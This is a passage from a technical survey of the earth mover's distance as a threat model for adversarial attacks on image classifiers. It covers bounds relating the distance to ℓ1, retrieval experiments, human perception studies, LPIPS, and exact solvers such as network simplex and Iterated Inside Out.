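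The measured distances for translations are smaller than the shifts themselves. On CIFAR-10, shifts of 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 pixels give distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.7. The paper gives no reason, but a plausible one is that mass is lost when part of the image moves out of the frame. Photographs usually fill the frame, and a uniform image shifted by the same amounts, with black filling the space left behind, would give distances of 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. On MNIST, shifts of 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 pixels give distances of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2. Lost mass probably explains less of this shortfall, because digits have a black margin. Rounding the shifts down to whole pixels would explain the first MNIST distance but not the last.

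Rotation and blur have no formula as simple as the one for translation, but a particular transport plan gives an upper limit for each. In a rotation by an angle θ, mass at distance r from the centre can move straight to its new position, 2r·sin(θ/2) away, or about 0.35r for 20°. The true earth mover's distance may be much smaller, because mass from a nearer pixel may fill the same place. For example, rotating a uniform ring about its centre gives a distance of zero. For a blur, the earth mover's distance is at most the average distance over which the blur spreads the mass of a single pixel, and blurring the inside of a uniform area adds nothing to it.

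These are large distances compared with typical attack budgets. The smallest figure in the table, 0.3, is already three times a budget of 0.1.

### Fine patterns are cheap and broad shading is expensive

A uniform grey row of 32 pixels has 1/32 of the mass on each pixel. One change moves the mass of every second pixel onto its neighbour, so that the row alternates between double brightness and black. Another adds a gentle ramp, from 20% darker at the left edge to 20% brighter at the right.

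| Change | Mass that moves | Average distance travelled | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Ramp | 0.05 | 21.3 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 1.07 |

The alternation turns half the pixels black, while the ramp changes no pixel by more than a fifth. But the earth mover's distance is about twice as large for the ramp, because its mass has to move across most of the row. The difference grows with the size of the image. In a row of 224 pixels, the distance is still 0.5 for the alternation but about 7.5 for the same ramp.

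This follows from the dual, where φ can change by at most 1 from one pixel to the next. To make Σ φᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ) large, φ should be high where pixels lose mass and low where they gain it. In the alternation, every losing pixel is next to a gaining one, so the best φ alternates between 1 and 0, which gives 16 × 1/32 = 0.5. In the ramp, all the losing pixels are on the left and all the gaining ones are on the right, so φ can fall steadily from 31 at the left end to 0 at the right end, and even small changes near the ends contribute a lot.

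If the bright and black stripes are each w pixels wide, half the mass moves by w pixels, so the distance is w/2. Widening the stripes from 1 pixel to 16 raises the distance from 0.5 to 8 but leaves every pixelwise norm unchanged, because each pixel still either doubles or drops to zero.

*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives a smooth version of the same example, the density 1 + sin(2πkx) on the interval from 0 to 1. As k grows, the waves become finer and the earth mover's distance to the uniform density shrinks towards zero. This distance is 1/(2πk) by the cumulative formula, while half the ℓ1 difference is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every k.

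The 2-Wasserstein distance similarly gives little weight to fine detail. *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion* (2020) relates it to a norm that divides the strength of each wave in the difference by the wave's frequency. Shirdhonkar and Jacobs, in *Approximate earth mover's distance in linear time*, use the same principle for a fast approximation that splits the difference into patterns of different sizes and gives the fine ones small weights. Craig and Yu (2024), in *Wavelet s-Wasserstein distances for 0 < s ⩽ 1*, show that Shirdhonkar and Jacobs's formula does not behave like the true distance under translation, and propose a version that includes coarser patterns.

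### Random noise

Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel consists mostly of fine variation, so mass should not have to travel far to even it out. Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, calculate how far. They take two copies of an n×n image and add separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each. (Noise can make pixels negative, and they handle this by adding the negative part of each image to the positive part of the other.) With neighbouring pixels one unit apart, the expected distance between the copies is at least

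n²σ/√π,

and at most 2√2·log₂n + 1/√2 times as much. The lower limit is half the expected ℓ1 difference, which is what the distance would be if every displaced unit of mass moved by a single pixel. The multiplier in the upper limit is about 15 for a 32×32 image and 29 for a 1024×1024 image, so it grows much more slowly than the width. The result assumes that the noise adds up to zero, that opposite edges of the image join up, and that n is a power of two.

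The logarithm comes from a proof that divides the image into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on down to single pixels. At each level, just enough mass moves to balance the blocks. There are fewer large blocks, and their imbalances are relatively small, but their mass has to travel further. These effects cancel out, so each of the log₂n levels adds about the same amount of work.

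With p = 2, long moves count for more, and noise matters less by comparison. In simulations, Lager and colleagues compared a clean image with a shifted copy and a noisy copy. Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, it took about 3.5 times as much noise as under the 1-Wasserstein distance to make the noisy copy as far from the clean image as the shifted copy was.

Adding noise can bring two images closer together when p is above 1. Suppose one image has a bright spot on the left and the other has one on the right. When p = 2, moving the spot a distance d in one step adds d² per unit of mass to the total, before taking the root. If there is noise in between, mass from the spot can move to a nearby noisy pixel, whose own mass moves on to the next, and so on. With k equal steps, the total falls to k × (d/k)² = d²/k, whereas it stays at d when p = 1. The reduction makes p = 2 an awkward choice where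 a larger disturbance should never bring two images closer together.

### How the distance relates to ℓ1

For all these differences, the earth mover's distance is not independent of pixelwise norms. If neighbouring pixels are one unit apart and D is the largest distance between any two pixels, then

½‖x − z‖₁ ≤ W(x, z) ≤ D · ½‖x − z‖₁.

Since x and z have the same total mass, the mass that some pixels lose equals the mass that others gain. Each amount is half of the ℓ1 difference, so the mass lost is m = ½‖x − z‖₁.

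1. For the lower limit, any plan has to remove at least m from the pixels that lose mass. Mass that leaves a pixel travels at least one unit, so the plan costs at least m.
2. For the upper limit, leave in place all the mass that the two images have in common, and move only the surplus m. No unit travels further than D, so this plan costs at most D·m.

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) proves both inequalities for distributions on any finite set of points, with the smallest distance between two points in place of 1. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018), a survey, lists them among the relations between the Wasserstein distance and other metrics. Levine and Feizi prove the lower limit for images and show that it is exact when all the mass is on one pixel and half of it moves to a neighbour. The ℓ1 difference is then 1 and the earth mover's distance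 is 0.5. The upper limit is exact when all the mass moves from one corner of the image to the opposite corner.

The two changes to the grey row fall near opposite ends of this range. The alternation has a distance of 0.5, which is the lower limit. For the ramp, the limits are 0.05 and 31 × 0.05 = 1.55, and the distance of 1.07 is more than two-thirds of the upper limit.

The lower limit implies that every image in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε is also in the ℓ1 ball of radius 2ε around the same original. For images whose pixel values are scaled to sum to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can therefore produce an ℓ1 difference of at most 0.2. A classifier that withstands every ℓ1 change of up to 0.2 would also withstand every such attack. Levine and Feizi use this as a baseline for their own guarantees and call the bound trivial but sometimes tight.

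The bound in the other direction is much less useful because of the factor D. In a 28×28 image, D is the distance between opposite corners, 27√2 ≈ 38.2 pixels. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 0.1 in earth mover's distance is therefore guaranteed to withstand only ℓ1 changes of up to 2 × 0.1 / 38.2, or about 0.005. The guarantee is weaker for larger images, since D grows with the width.

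## Retrieval experiments and studies of human judgement

The definition of earth mover's distance determines which changes to an image count as small, but only experiments can show whether people see them as small too. The oldest evidence comes from image retrieval, where a program ranks the images in a collection by their distance from a query image. In more recent studies, people look at altered images and report what they notice.

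### Searching photographs by colour

Rubner and colleagues ran two colour experiments on their 20,000 photographs from the Corel Stock Photo Library, comparing the earth mover's distance with several histogram measures. The ℓ1 distance, the χ² statistic and the Jeffrey divergence all compare histograms bin by bin. For two histograms h and k, χ² is Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)²/mᵢ, where mᵢ is the average of hᵢ and kᵢ, so a given difference counts for more in a nearly empty bin. The Jeffrey divergence is Σ (hᵢ log(hᵢ/mᵢ) + kᵢ log(kᵢ/mᵢ)), and it gave almost the same results as χ². The quadratic-form distance accounts for how similar the colours of different bins are, but it matches the same mass to several bins at once, whereas a transport plan sends each piece of mass to one place.

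For the first experiment, the researchers took 94 photographs and drew 16 separate sets of 8 random pixels from each, which gave 1,504 samples. Each sample served as a query, and the other samples from the same photograph counted as relevant. They scored each measure by precision, the share of retrieved samples that were relevant, and recall, the share of relevant samples that were retrieved. The earth mover's distance did best, even though its signatures had only 8 colours and the histograms had 128 bins.

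A small example shows why the earth mover's distance has an advantage with so few pixels. Suppose one sample has the grey values 100 and 150, another has 104 and 155, and a third has 20 and 240. If the bins are four levels wide, no two samples share a bin, so every bin-by-bin measure treats all three as completely different. The earth mover's distance is 4.5 between the first two samples and 85 between the first and third.

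The advantage of the earth mover's distance shrinks with more data. When Rubner and Tomasi used 32 pixels per sample, almost every measure did well, and the earth mover's distance on signatures did slightly worse than most.

In the second experiment, Rubner and colleagues searched the full collection for 75 photographs of red cars and 157 of brown horses in green fields, with ten queries for each. They used coarse histograms, in which an average photograph filled 15.3 bins, and fine ones, in which it filled 39. The earth mover's distance on signatures performed best for both subjects. On histograms, it beat the other measures in every case except the horses with coarse bins, where χ² and the Jeffrey divergence did better. Rubner and colleagues explain this exception by noting that the centres of coarse bins are far apart, and distances in their colour space match perception only when they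 are short. The bin-by-bin measures work less well with fine bins, which separate similar colours.

Rubner and Tomasi report the results as curves, so precision can only be estimated from the plots. For the first 250 retrieved images, the scale for the number of relevant ones ends at 20 for the cars and 70 for the horses. Even the best measure therefore had a precision of at most about 8% for cars and 28% for horses at that point. Colour alone is a poor way to find a car, since many other photographs have similar colours. The experiment can rank the measures, but it does not show that any of them finds most of the images a user wants.

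They also show each distance's top eight results for one red-car query. Besides the query itself, the earth mover's distance returned seven pictures, five of them from the same Corel set of 100 pictures as the query. The Jeffrey divergence found three from that set, χ² and the quadratic-form distance two each, and ℓ1 one. This is a single query, and a picture from another set might also have matched it well.

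No outside viewers judged similarity in either experiment. In the first, two samples counted as similar if they came from the same photograph. In the second, the researchers chose the relevant pictures themselves, looking for subjects whose meaning correlated with their colours.

### Texture, and where simpler measures win

To compare textures, Rubner and colleagues used 24 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The filters turn each pixel's neighbourhood into a list of 24 numbers, and a signature summarises the most common lists in an image. In one test, the query was a patch of zebra stripes and the collection held 500 animal photographs, 34 of which showed zebras. With partial matching, the first 16 results all showed zebras.

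Rubner and Tomasi compared the measures on small patches from 94 textures in the Brodatz album, a standard collection of texture photographs. χ² and the Jeffrey divergence did best with 12 filters, but with 40 filters the earth mover's distance gave the best results overall.

*Empirical Evaluation of Dissimilarity Measures for Color and Texture* (Puzicha, Rubner and colleagues, 1999) is the most systematic comparison. It used more than 1,000 hours of computing time to test nine measures on classification, retrieval and segmentation (dividing an image into regions of uniform texture). The sample size ranged from 4 to 64 pixels for colour and from 8×8 to 256×256 pixels for texture, and no measure was best overall.

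| Condition | What did best |
|---|---|
| Colour, small samples | Earth mover's distance |
| Texture, small samples | Comparing only the mean and spread of each filter's responses |
| Colour or texture, large samples | χ² and the Jeffrey divergence |
| Dividing an image into textures | χ², with a median error of 6.6% |

Puzicha and colleagues left the earth mover's distance out of the segmentation test because it took too long to compute. For the same reason, they limited it to 32 bins in the other tests, while the other measures had up to 256. But only its bins were fitted to each image, so some of its success may come from the signatures and not from transport. The red-car results suggest that transport helps too, since the earth mover's distance also performed best there when every measure used the same histograms.

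Rubner and Tomasi wrote the 1999 comparison with two co-authors, so it is not an independent test of their method, but if anything this makes its unfavourable results more convincing. Its results for large samples contradict a claim in the 2025 overview *Wasserstein Distances on Quantum Structures* that matching by Wasserstein distance gives higher retrieval precision than any other common metric.

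### From colours to pixel positions

In these retrieval experiments, mass moves between colours or textures, whereas in the adversarial threat model, brightness moves between pixel positions, so success in retrieval is weak evidence that the distance suits the threat model. *Monge-Kantorovich quantiles and ranks for image data* (2025) treats images as mass on pixels and states that the 2-Wasserstein distance between them encodes information related to human perception, but the retrieval experiments do not establish this.

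Rubner and colleagues illustrate the five-dimensional version of the distance, which compares both colour and position, with a single query, a photograph of a skier. Adding position gave matches with a more similar layout but slightly less exact colours. They report no precision figures for this version.

Retrieval also differs from the adversarial setting in scale, because a search engine ranks photographs of different scenes, while an adversarial image is nearly identical to its original. The earth mover's distance did best in retrieval when the correct matches were only moderately similar to the query, and lost its lead when they were very similar. If that result carries over to pixel positions at all, it is a reason to doubt that the distance is especially good at judging tiny changes.

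Rubner and Tomasi make one comparison with human data, again for texture. They used a version of the earth mover's distance that ignores rotation, and arranged 16 textures on a plane so that the gaps between them matched these distances as closely as possible. One axis seemed to run from fine to coarse textures, and the other from textures with a single dominant direction to those without one. Earlier psychological experiments had found that people rely most on coarseness and directionality to tell textures apart. The match is encouraging, but Rubner and Tomasi interpreted the axes by eye.

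### What people notice in altered images

Most human studies of adversarial images test pixelwise norms. These norms can be large for changes that people hardly notice, or small for changes that alter what they see.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give examples of images that look alike but are far apart under Lp-norms. In one, a photograph of a dog looks much the same after a slight shift and rotation, although at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values change. The earth mover's distance handles small shifts more sensibly, but even shifting the whole image by one pixel produces a distance about ten times a budget of 0.1.

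To test the opposite failure, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels), ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten answers. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the classifier, while keeping them close to the originals in that study's norm. The groups were separate, so nobody saw both an image and its altered version.

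In the ℓ0 study, changing about 31 of the 784 pixels (4%) in an image of a handwritten digit reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Sharif and colleagues conclude that closeness in the norms they tested is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Changes like this also expose a problem with training for robustness, because a classifier that ignores every change within a budget will also ignore those that alter what the image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes altering 100 MNIST digits so that people would read a different digit while the classifier's answer stayed the same. On the successful examples, classifiers that were more robust to ordinary attacks agreed with people less often.

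An earth mover's distance budget of 0.1 would restrict such redrawing but not prevent it, because a stroke containing 2% of a digit's ink could still move five pixels.

### A direct test of the earth mover's distance

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how much an image must change before people notice. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration until it was just noticeable. The ten kinds of alteration included scattered dots, coloured boxes and the output of two adversarial attacks. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

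If a distance matched perception, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same value. They did not:

| Photograph and measure | One alteration | Another alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, ℓ1 | 8,928 for 96 scattered pixels | 1,068,581 for a one-step attack |
| Macaw, ℓ2 | 1,049 for a many-step attack | 4,402 for a change to the whole image |
| Cat, ℓ∞ | 12 for a large box | 35 for a small box |

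These are medians, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

Another comparison rules out every ℓp norm as a measure of what people notice. Two alterations of the cat photograph each changed 288 red values by an amount a. The median a at which people noticed the change was 62 when the pixels were scattered and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. The ℓp norm is a × 288^(1/p) wherever the pixels are, so the two medians should be the same if an ℓp norm determined what people notice.

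Sen and colleagues also tested the earth mover's distance. For the cat image, a just-noticeable change to the whole image gave a much larger distance than a just-noticeable change to a small box. They rejected it as a measure of visibility, along with distances between a neural network's internal responses, as well as structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. The ℓ3 norm varied least across the just-noticeable images, though it still varied considerably.

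This result is less damaging to the adversarial version than it seems, because the study appears to have measured transport between pixel values, not between positions. Its formula is one-dimensional and treats the images as histograms. It also uses the distance from each photograph to an all-black image, which would have no mass to move if brightness were mass on pixels. If the study did measure transport between pixel values, the box, which covers about 0.1% of the photograph, can shift only about 0.1% of the histogram, while a change to the whole image can shift all of it, so a mismatch between the two is almost inevitable.

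None of the human studies described here used images from a Wasserstein ball over pixel positions, and no other study that did has turned up, so it is unknown whether people notice changes within the usual budgets. The method of Sen and colleagues would suit this question well. Participants could strengthen a fine alternating pattern and a gradual ramp in brightness until they just noticed each one. If the earth mover's distance tracks visibility, it should be about the same for both at that point.

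### Learned perceptual metrics

The main rival is a distance computed by a neural network. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs. It rescales the responses of the network's internal layers, joins them into one long list φ(x) for each image, and measures

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original version also learns from human judgements how much weight each response should get.

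Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used adversarial images to test LPIPS without these learned weights. Participants saw two images for a second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether they were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven attacks at three strengths each. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so few were guessing.

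The correlation between LPIPS and the share of people who noticed a change was 0.94 with the best network. Even a network with random parameters did better than ℓ2. These correlations use averages over groups of attacked images, so they do not measure how well LPIPS predicts what people will notice in a single image. The seven attacks included one that bends images slightly and one that recolours them, but none that limited the earth mover's distance.

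Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS as a threat model. They trained a classifier on attacks within an LPIPS bound and tested it against five other attacks on images from 100 ImageNet classes. It withstood all five on 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained against only one of those attacks. This is a practical advantage for LPIPS, and their study reports no comparable result for the earth mover's distance.

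Hand-designed measures can also correlate well with human ratings. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 18 people rated 360 attacked images on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The correlation with their ratings was 0.936 for SSIM and 0.977 for a measure called Most Apparent Distortion. The study did not test the earth mover's distance.

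These high figures are consistent with Sen and colleagues' rejection of SSIM. Fezza and colleagues used images that ranged from apparently unaltered to badly damaged, and many measures will rise with the damage. Sen and colleagues ran a harder test by keeping visibility constant and varying the kind of change. Their test is also closer to what a threat model needs, because an attacker will look for the kind of change that the distance underrates.

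The kind of change made to an image affects how people judge it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports how often people preferred an attacked image to the original, where 50% means no preference. When the researchers enlarged ordinary adversarial noise to an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.34, the figure fell from 49.7% to 33.2%. A similar enlargement of colour-changing attacks lowered it only from 47.6% to 43.7%.

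Changes that look natural can still be noticeable, though. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 people judge images from six attacks that have no pixelwise limit. Three altered colours and three used image generators, and people could tell that images from all six had been modified. Fazlija and colleagues argue that automatic metrics are a poor substitute for asking people. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, lists SSIM and LPIPS among the usual measures of imperceptibility, but also warns that such measures do not always match human perception.

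### Newer measures based on transport

*Drop-In Perceptual Optimization for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, uses Wasserstein distortion, a measure that combines transport with learned features. LPIPS compares feature responses at matching positions, so two pictures of the same lawn can be far apart if the blades of grass are in different places. Wasserstein distortion compares statistics of the responses over a neighbourhood whose width depends on a parameter σ. When σ is large, the exact position of each blade does not matter, and when σ shrinks to zero, the comparison is point by point again. The idea comes from models of peripheral vision, in which the eye keeps a summary of each region rather than every detail.

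This compares collections of features and does not penalize moving brightness across the image, so it is closer to the texture signatures of 2000 than to the adversarial threat model. Any success it has with human viewers would not carry over to a Wasserstein ball on pixels.

*Instant Video Models* (2025) stays closer to pixel positions, proposing a transport distance for images or network responses. A transport plan can move mass or, as with the flat norm, create or destroy it, so the distance can register a change in overall brightness. Each unit created or destroyed adds an adjustable penalty γ. The distance is meant to make video processing more stable from frame to frame, not to predict what people notice.

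### The case for an explicit formula

Even if LPIPS matches people better on average, one reason to prefer a distance with an explicit formula is that a network used to measure distance can have the same weaknesses as the network under attack. Sen and colleagues found evidence of this in the macaw photograph. The distance between a network's internal responses was 1.8 for just-noticeable scattered dots but 13.6 for a just-noticeable adversarial attack. People found the two changes equally hard to see, but the attack had been designed to disturb that network. Laidlaw and colleagues can reduce this problem by measuring distance with a different network from the one they attack, but that network may have its own weaknesses.

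It is also possible to prove properties of an explicit distance. Lager and colleagues show that the error that noise adds to one version of the 2-Wasserstein distance grows with the square root of the noise level, so four times as much noise roughly doubles the error, whereas it quadruples the error in ordinary ℓ2 distance. *Monge-Kantorovich quantiles and ranks for image data* converts images into lists of numbers whose straight-line distance is never less than the 2-Wasserstein distance. Features from a deep network don't have this guarantee.

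An explicit formula makes a threat model possible to check, but it doesn't show that the model agrees with human vision. Pixelwise norms have explicit formulas too, and they failed the human tests. The formula does make it possible to find weak points in advance. On a uniform grey area, for instance, a budget of 0.1 allows an attacker to make columns of pixels alternately 20% brighter and 20% darker. Whether people would notice those stripes depends on the screen and the viewing distance, which the formula doesn't include.

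## Computing the distance exactly

The earth mover's distance is hard to compute mainly because the transport plan is large. It has an entry for every pair of pixels, so doubling the width and height of both images makes the plan sixteen times larger.

| Image or colour channel | Pixels | Entries in the plan | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 784 | 614,656 | 4.9 MB |
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 8.4 MB |
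| 128×128 | 16,384 | 268 million | 2.1 GB |
| 224×224 | 50,176 | 2.5 billion | 20 GB |

The ground distances fill a table of the same size, and *PDOT* (2024) gives the same memory figures for it at 32×32 and 128×128. *HOT* (2024) limited each program to 24 GB in its experiments, and the commercial solver Gurobi ran out of memory at 256×256.

Almost all of these entries can be zero. For two images with n pixels each, there is always a best plan with at most 2n − 1 non-zero entries (1,567 for 28×28 images), and the hard part is finding which entries are non-zero.

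### The transportation simplex on a small table

The transportation simplex starts with any valid plan that uses few routes, then swaps one route at a time for a better one until no swap improves the plan. *Iterated Inside Out* (Bargetto, Della Croce and Scatamacchia, 2023) gives an example with three sources that hold 30 units of mass each and three destinations that need 20, 50 and 20. The table shows the ground distances, with the amounts in the starting plan in brackets.

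| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (20) | 1 (10) | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (10) | 5 (20) |
| 3 | 6 | 1 (30) | 2 |

This plan costs 250. Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. **Set the fees.** Choose a fee for each source and each destination so that the two fees add up to the ground distance on every route in use. These are the contractor's fees from the dual problem. If source 1 has a fee of 0, the other sources also get 0, and the destinations get 5, 1 and 5.
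2. **Find an overpriced route.** Between source 2 and destination 1 the fees add up to 5, but the ground distance is only 1. Each unit sent that way therefore saves 4.
3. **Shift mass around a loop.** To keep all the totals right, each extra unit from 2 to 1 means one unit less from 1 to 1, one more from 1 to 2, and one less from 2 to 2. The change in cost is 1 − 5 + 1 − 1 = −4. After 10 units, the route from 2 to 2 is empty and leaves the plan.

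Three rounds are enough if each one opens the route with the largest saving per unit:

| Round | Route opened | Saving per unit | Units shifted | Route closed | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 to 2 | 210 |
| 2 | 3 to 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 140 |
| 3 | 2 to 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 to 3 | 110 |

The third round reopens a route that the first round closed, so a route closed early can still belong to the best plan. The fees are now 0 for every source and 1, 1 and 2 for the destinations, and no route is overpriced. The contractor's bill is 20 × 1 + 50 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 110, which equals the cost of the plan, so no plan can be cheaper.

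### Network simplex in theory and practice

The five routes in use always connect the six points without forming a loop, which makes them a tree. Adding a route creates one loop. Network simplex stores this tree, so it can find the loop by following a path instead of searching the whole table. These paths are short in practice. In tests by Bargetto and colleagues with 16,000 sources and 16,000 destinations, the paths averaged 72 points in one phase of the algorithm and 121 in the other, out of 32,000.

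The program spends most of its time updating the fees and looking for an overpriced route, which can mean checking all n² routes. It can save time by taking the first overpriced route it finds, or by searching a shortlist of nearby destinations first. It only has to check every route at the end, to confirm that none is overpriced.

Rubner and colleagues note that simplex methods can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. In the 1990s James Orlin gave the first proof that network simplex can run in polynomial time, according to *A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* (2025). Ordinary problems are far easier. Rubner and colleagues measured computing times on a 195 MHz workstation for random signatures with up to 100 entries, and the times grew roughly as n³ log n.

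This was practical because their colour signatures were so short that a typical plan had about 77 entries. They also avoided most of the computations by using the centroid bound to rule out photographs whose average colour was too far from the query's. Their approach was not meant for raw pixels. *Code for the Earth Movers Distance (EMD)* has a default limit of 100 entries per signature, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

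### Moving mass one pixel at a time

The shape of the pixel grid makes a much smaller problem possible. Ling and Okada (2007) showed that with the city-block ground distance, mass only ever needs to move between adjacent pixels. The proof converts plans into flows between neighbours, and back again:

1. Take any plan and replace each move with single steps, first along the row and then along the column. The city-block distance counts exactly these steps, so the cost stays the same.
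2. Take any flow between neighbours and trace the mass from the pixels that lose it to the pixels that gain it, dropping closed loops, which only add cost. A path of k steps joins two pixels that are at most k apart, so moving the mass directly costs no more.

The cheapest plan and the cheapest flow therefore cost the same. If mass moves both ways between two neighbours, the opposite flows cancel and the cost falls, so a single signed number f for each neighbouring pair is enough. The problem becomes

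min over f of Σ |f|, subject to outflow − inflow = xᵢ − zᵢ at every pixel i.

A 28×28 image has 28 × 27 horizontal pairs of neighboring pixels and as many vertical pairs, so it needs 1,512 net flows instead of the 614,656 entries in a transport plan. A 224×224 channel needs 99,904 flows instead of 2.5 billion entries. Levine and Feizi build their robustness guarantees on the same flows.

In a single row of pixels, the cumulative sums determine every flow, so one pass along the row computes the distance. In two dimensions, mass can also circulate around any 2×2 block of pixels without changing how much ends up on each pixel. A 28×28 image has 27 × 27 = 729 of these blocks, and solving the problem means choosing the best circulation around each one.

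### Straight-line distances need more links

The reduction works because single steps add up to the city-block distance, so it does not apply to the straight-line distance that Wong and colleagues use.

*On the Computation of Kantorovich-Wasserstein Distances between 2D-Histograms* (Bassetti, Gualandi and Veneroni, 2018) deals with this by adding longer links. A move of three pixels right and one down needs its own link because no other pixel lies on the line between its ends, but a move of six right and two down is covered exactly by two of those links. Keeping every link that cannot be split this way gives the exact distance, but in large images this means keeping links for about 61% (6/π²) of all pairs of pixels.

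Keeping only links that span at most L pixels in each direction makes the network far smaller and keeps the error bounded. With L = 2, a move of four pixels right and one down must pass through a pixel slightly off the straight line, which makes the path about 2.7% too long, close to the worst case. With L = 3 and 128×128 images, the average computing time fell from 58 seconds to 0.75 seconds, and the average error was 0.46%.

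Linking each pixel to the eight surrounding it is enough for an exact answer under the chessboard distance, which is the larger of the horizontal and vertical separations.

### Minimum-cost flow: bounds and timings

All of these are minimum-cost flow problems. Some points in a network have a surplus, others have a shortage, and each link has a cost per unit of flow. The task is to find the flow that uses the surpluses to fill the shortages at the lowest total cost. One of Orlin's algorithms solves a problem with n points and k links in time at most proportional to n log n × (n log n + k). If every pixel is linked to every other, k is about n² and the bound is n³ log n. If only neighbouring pixels are linked, k is proportional to n and the bound falls to n² (log n)².

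Chen and colleagues (2022) proved a much stronger bound for integer masses and costs of moderate size. Their algorithm takes time k^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The time is therefore almost proportional to the number of links and, on the network of neighbouring pixels, to the number of pixels. This is a major theoretical result, but the hidden factors can be large, and the timings below all come from other algorithms.

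Most of these timings use DOTmark, a benchmark from Schrieber, Schuhmacher and Gottschlich (2016). It has ten classes of ten greyscale images, including photographs, microscope images and random patterns, in sizes from 32×32 to 512×512. Pairing the images within each class gives 450 problems at each size.

Bassetti and colleagues first tried seven programs, including Rubner's code and three of Gurobi's methods, on 45 pairs of 32×32 images. The network simplex in LEMON, an open-source C++ library, was clearly the fastest. They then ran it on all of DOTmark on a workstation with a 3.3 GHz Intel Xeon W-2155 processor and 32 GB of memory. The table shows the average time per pair to compute the exact distance.

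| Image size | City-block distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.002 s | 0.075 s |
| 64×64 | 0.023 s | 2.0 s |
| 128×128 | 0.35 s | 58 s |
| 256×256 | 6.7 s | out of memory |
| 512×512 | 182 s | out of memory |

At 128×128, the choice of ground distance changes the average running time by a factor of more than 150. With the city-block distance, quadrupling the number of pixels multiplies the average time by 12 to 27, so the time grows roughly with the square of the number of pixels. Times for individual pairs vary widely, and the slowest 512×512 pair took 1,057 seconds with the city-block distance.

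Ling and Okada's own program uses the same network of neighbours but a different algorithm. On the 45 pairs of classic test images, LEMON's network simplex was faster at every size above 32×32, and its lead grew with image size.

### Capping the ground distance

Pele and Werman (2009) shrink the network in another way, by capping the ground distance at a value T. All routes that were T or longer then have length T, so they can share a single hub. The link from each source to the hub has length T, and the link from the hub to each destination has length zero. Only routes shorter than T need their own links.

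For 28×28 images with the city-block distance, a cap of T = 5 leaves 28,844 direct routes and 1,568 links to and from the hub, about a twentieth of the original number. This is still many more than the 1,512 neighbouring pairs, but a cap works with any ground distance, including distances between colours, where there is no grid to use.

The algorithm is exact, but it computes a different distance. The cap may even help in retrieval, for the same reason as the levelling-off ground distance of Rubner and colleagues, but it is riskier in a threat model. With T = 5 and a budget of 0.1, an attacker could move 2% of the mass anywhere in the image. Without the cap, the same budget moves less than 0.2% of the mass from one corner of a 28×28 image to the opposite one.

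### The fastest exact solvers

*Iterated Inside Out* speeds up the simplex method by updating the fees less often. It has two alternating phases:

1. Open many overpriced routes, one after another, using the same fees throughout. The plan then usually has more routes than a tree can hold.
2. Go through the added routes and shift mass around loops until the routes in use form a tree again. Only then recompute the fees.

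In the 3×3 example, the first phase opens the routes from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 3, which lowers the cost from 250 to 150. The second phase reduces it to 110, the minimum. The algorithm computes the fees twice, once at the start and once to confirm the answer, whereas the ordinary simplex method computes them four times.

Bargetto and colleagues compared it with a LEMON-based network simplex on a laptop-class Intel i7-1165G7 processor with 16 GB of memory:

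| Sources and destinations | LEMON-based network simplex | Iterated Inside Out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 each | 0.25 s | 0.05 s |
| 4,000 each | 3.7 s | 0.70 s |
| 12,000 each | 50 s | 6.6 s |
| 16,000 each | out of memory | 16 s |

The smallest and largest of these problems are about as big as those for 32×32 and 128×128 images. But their costs are random numbers rather than distances between pixels, so the times are weak evidence of how fast either program would run on images.

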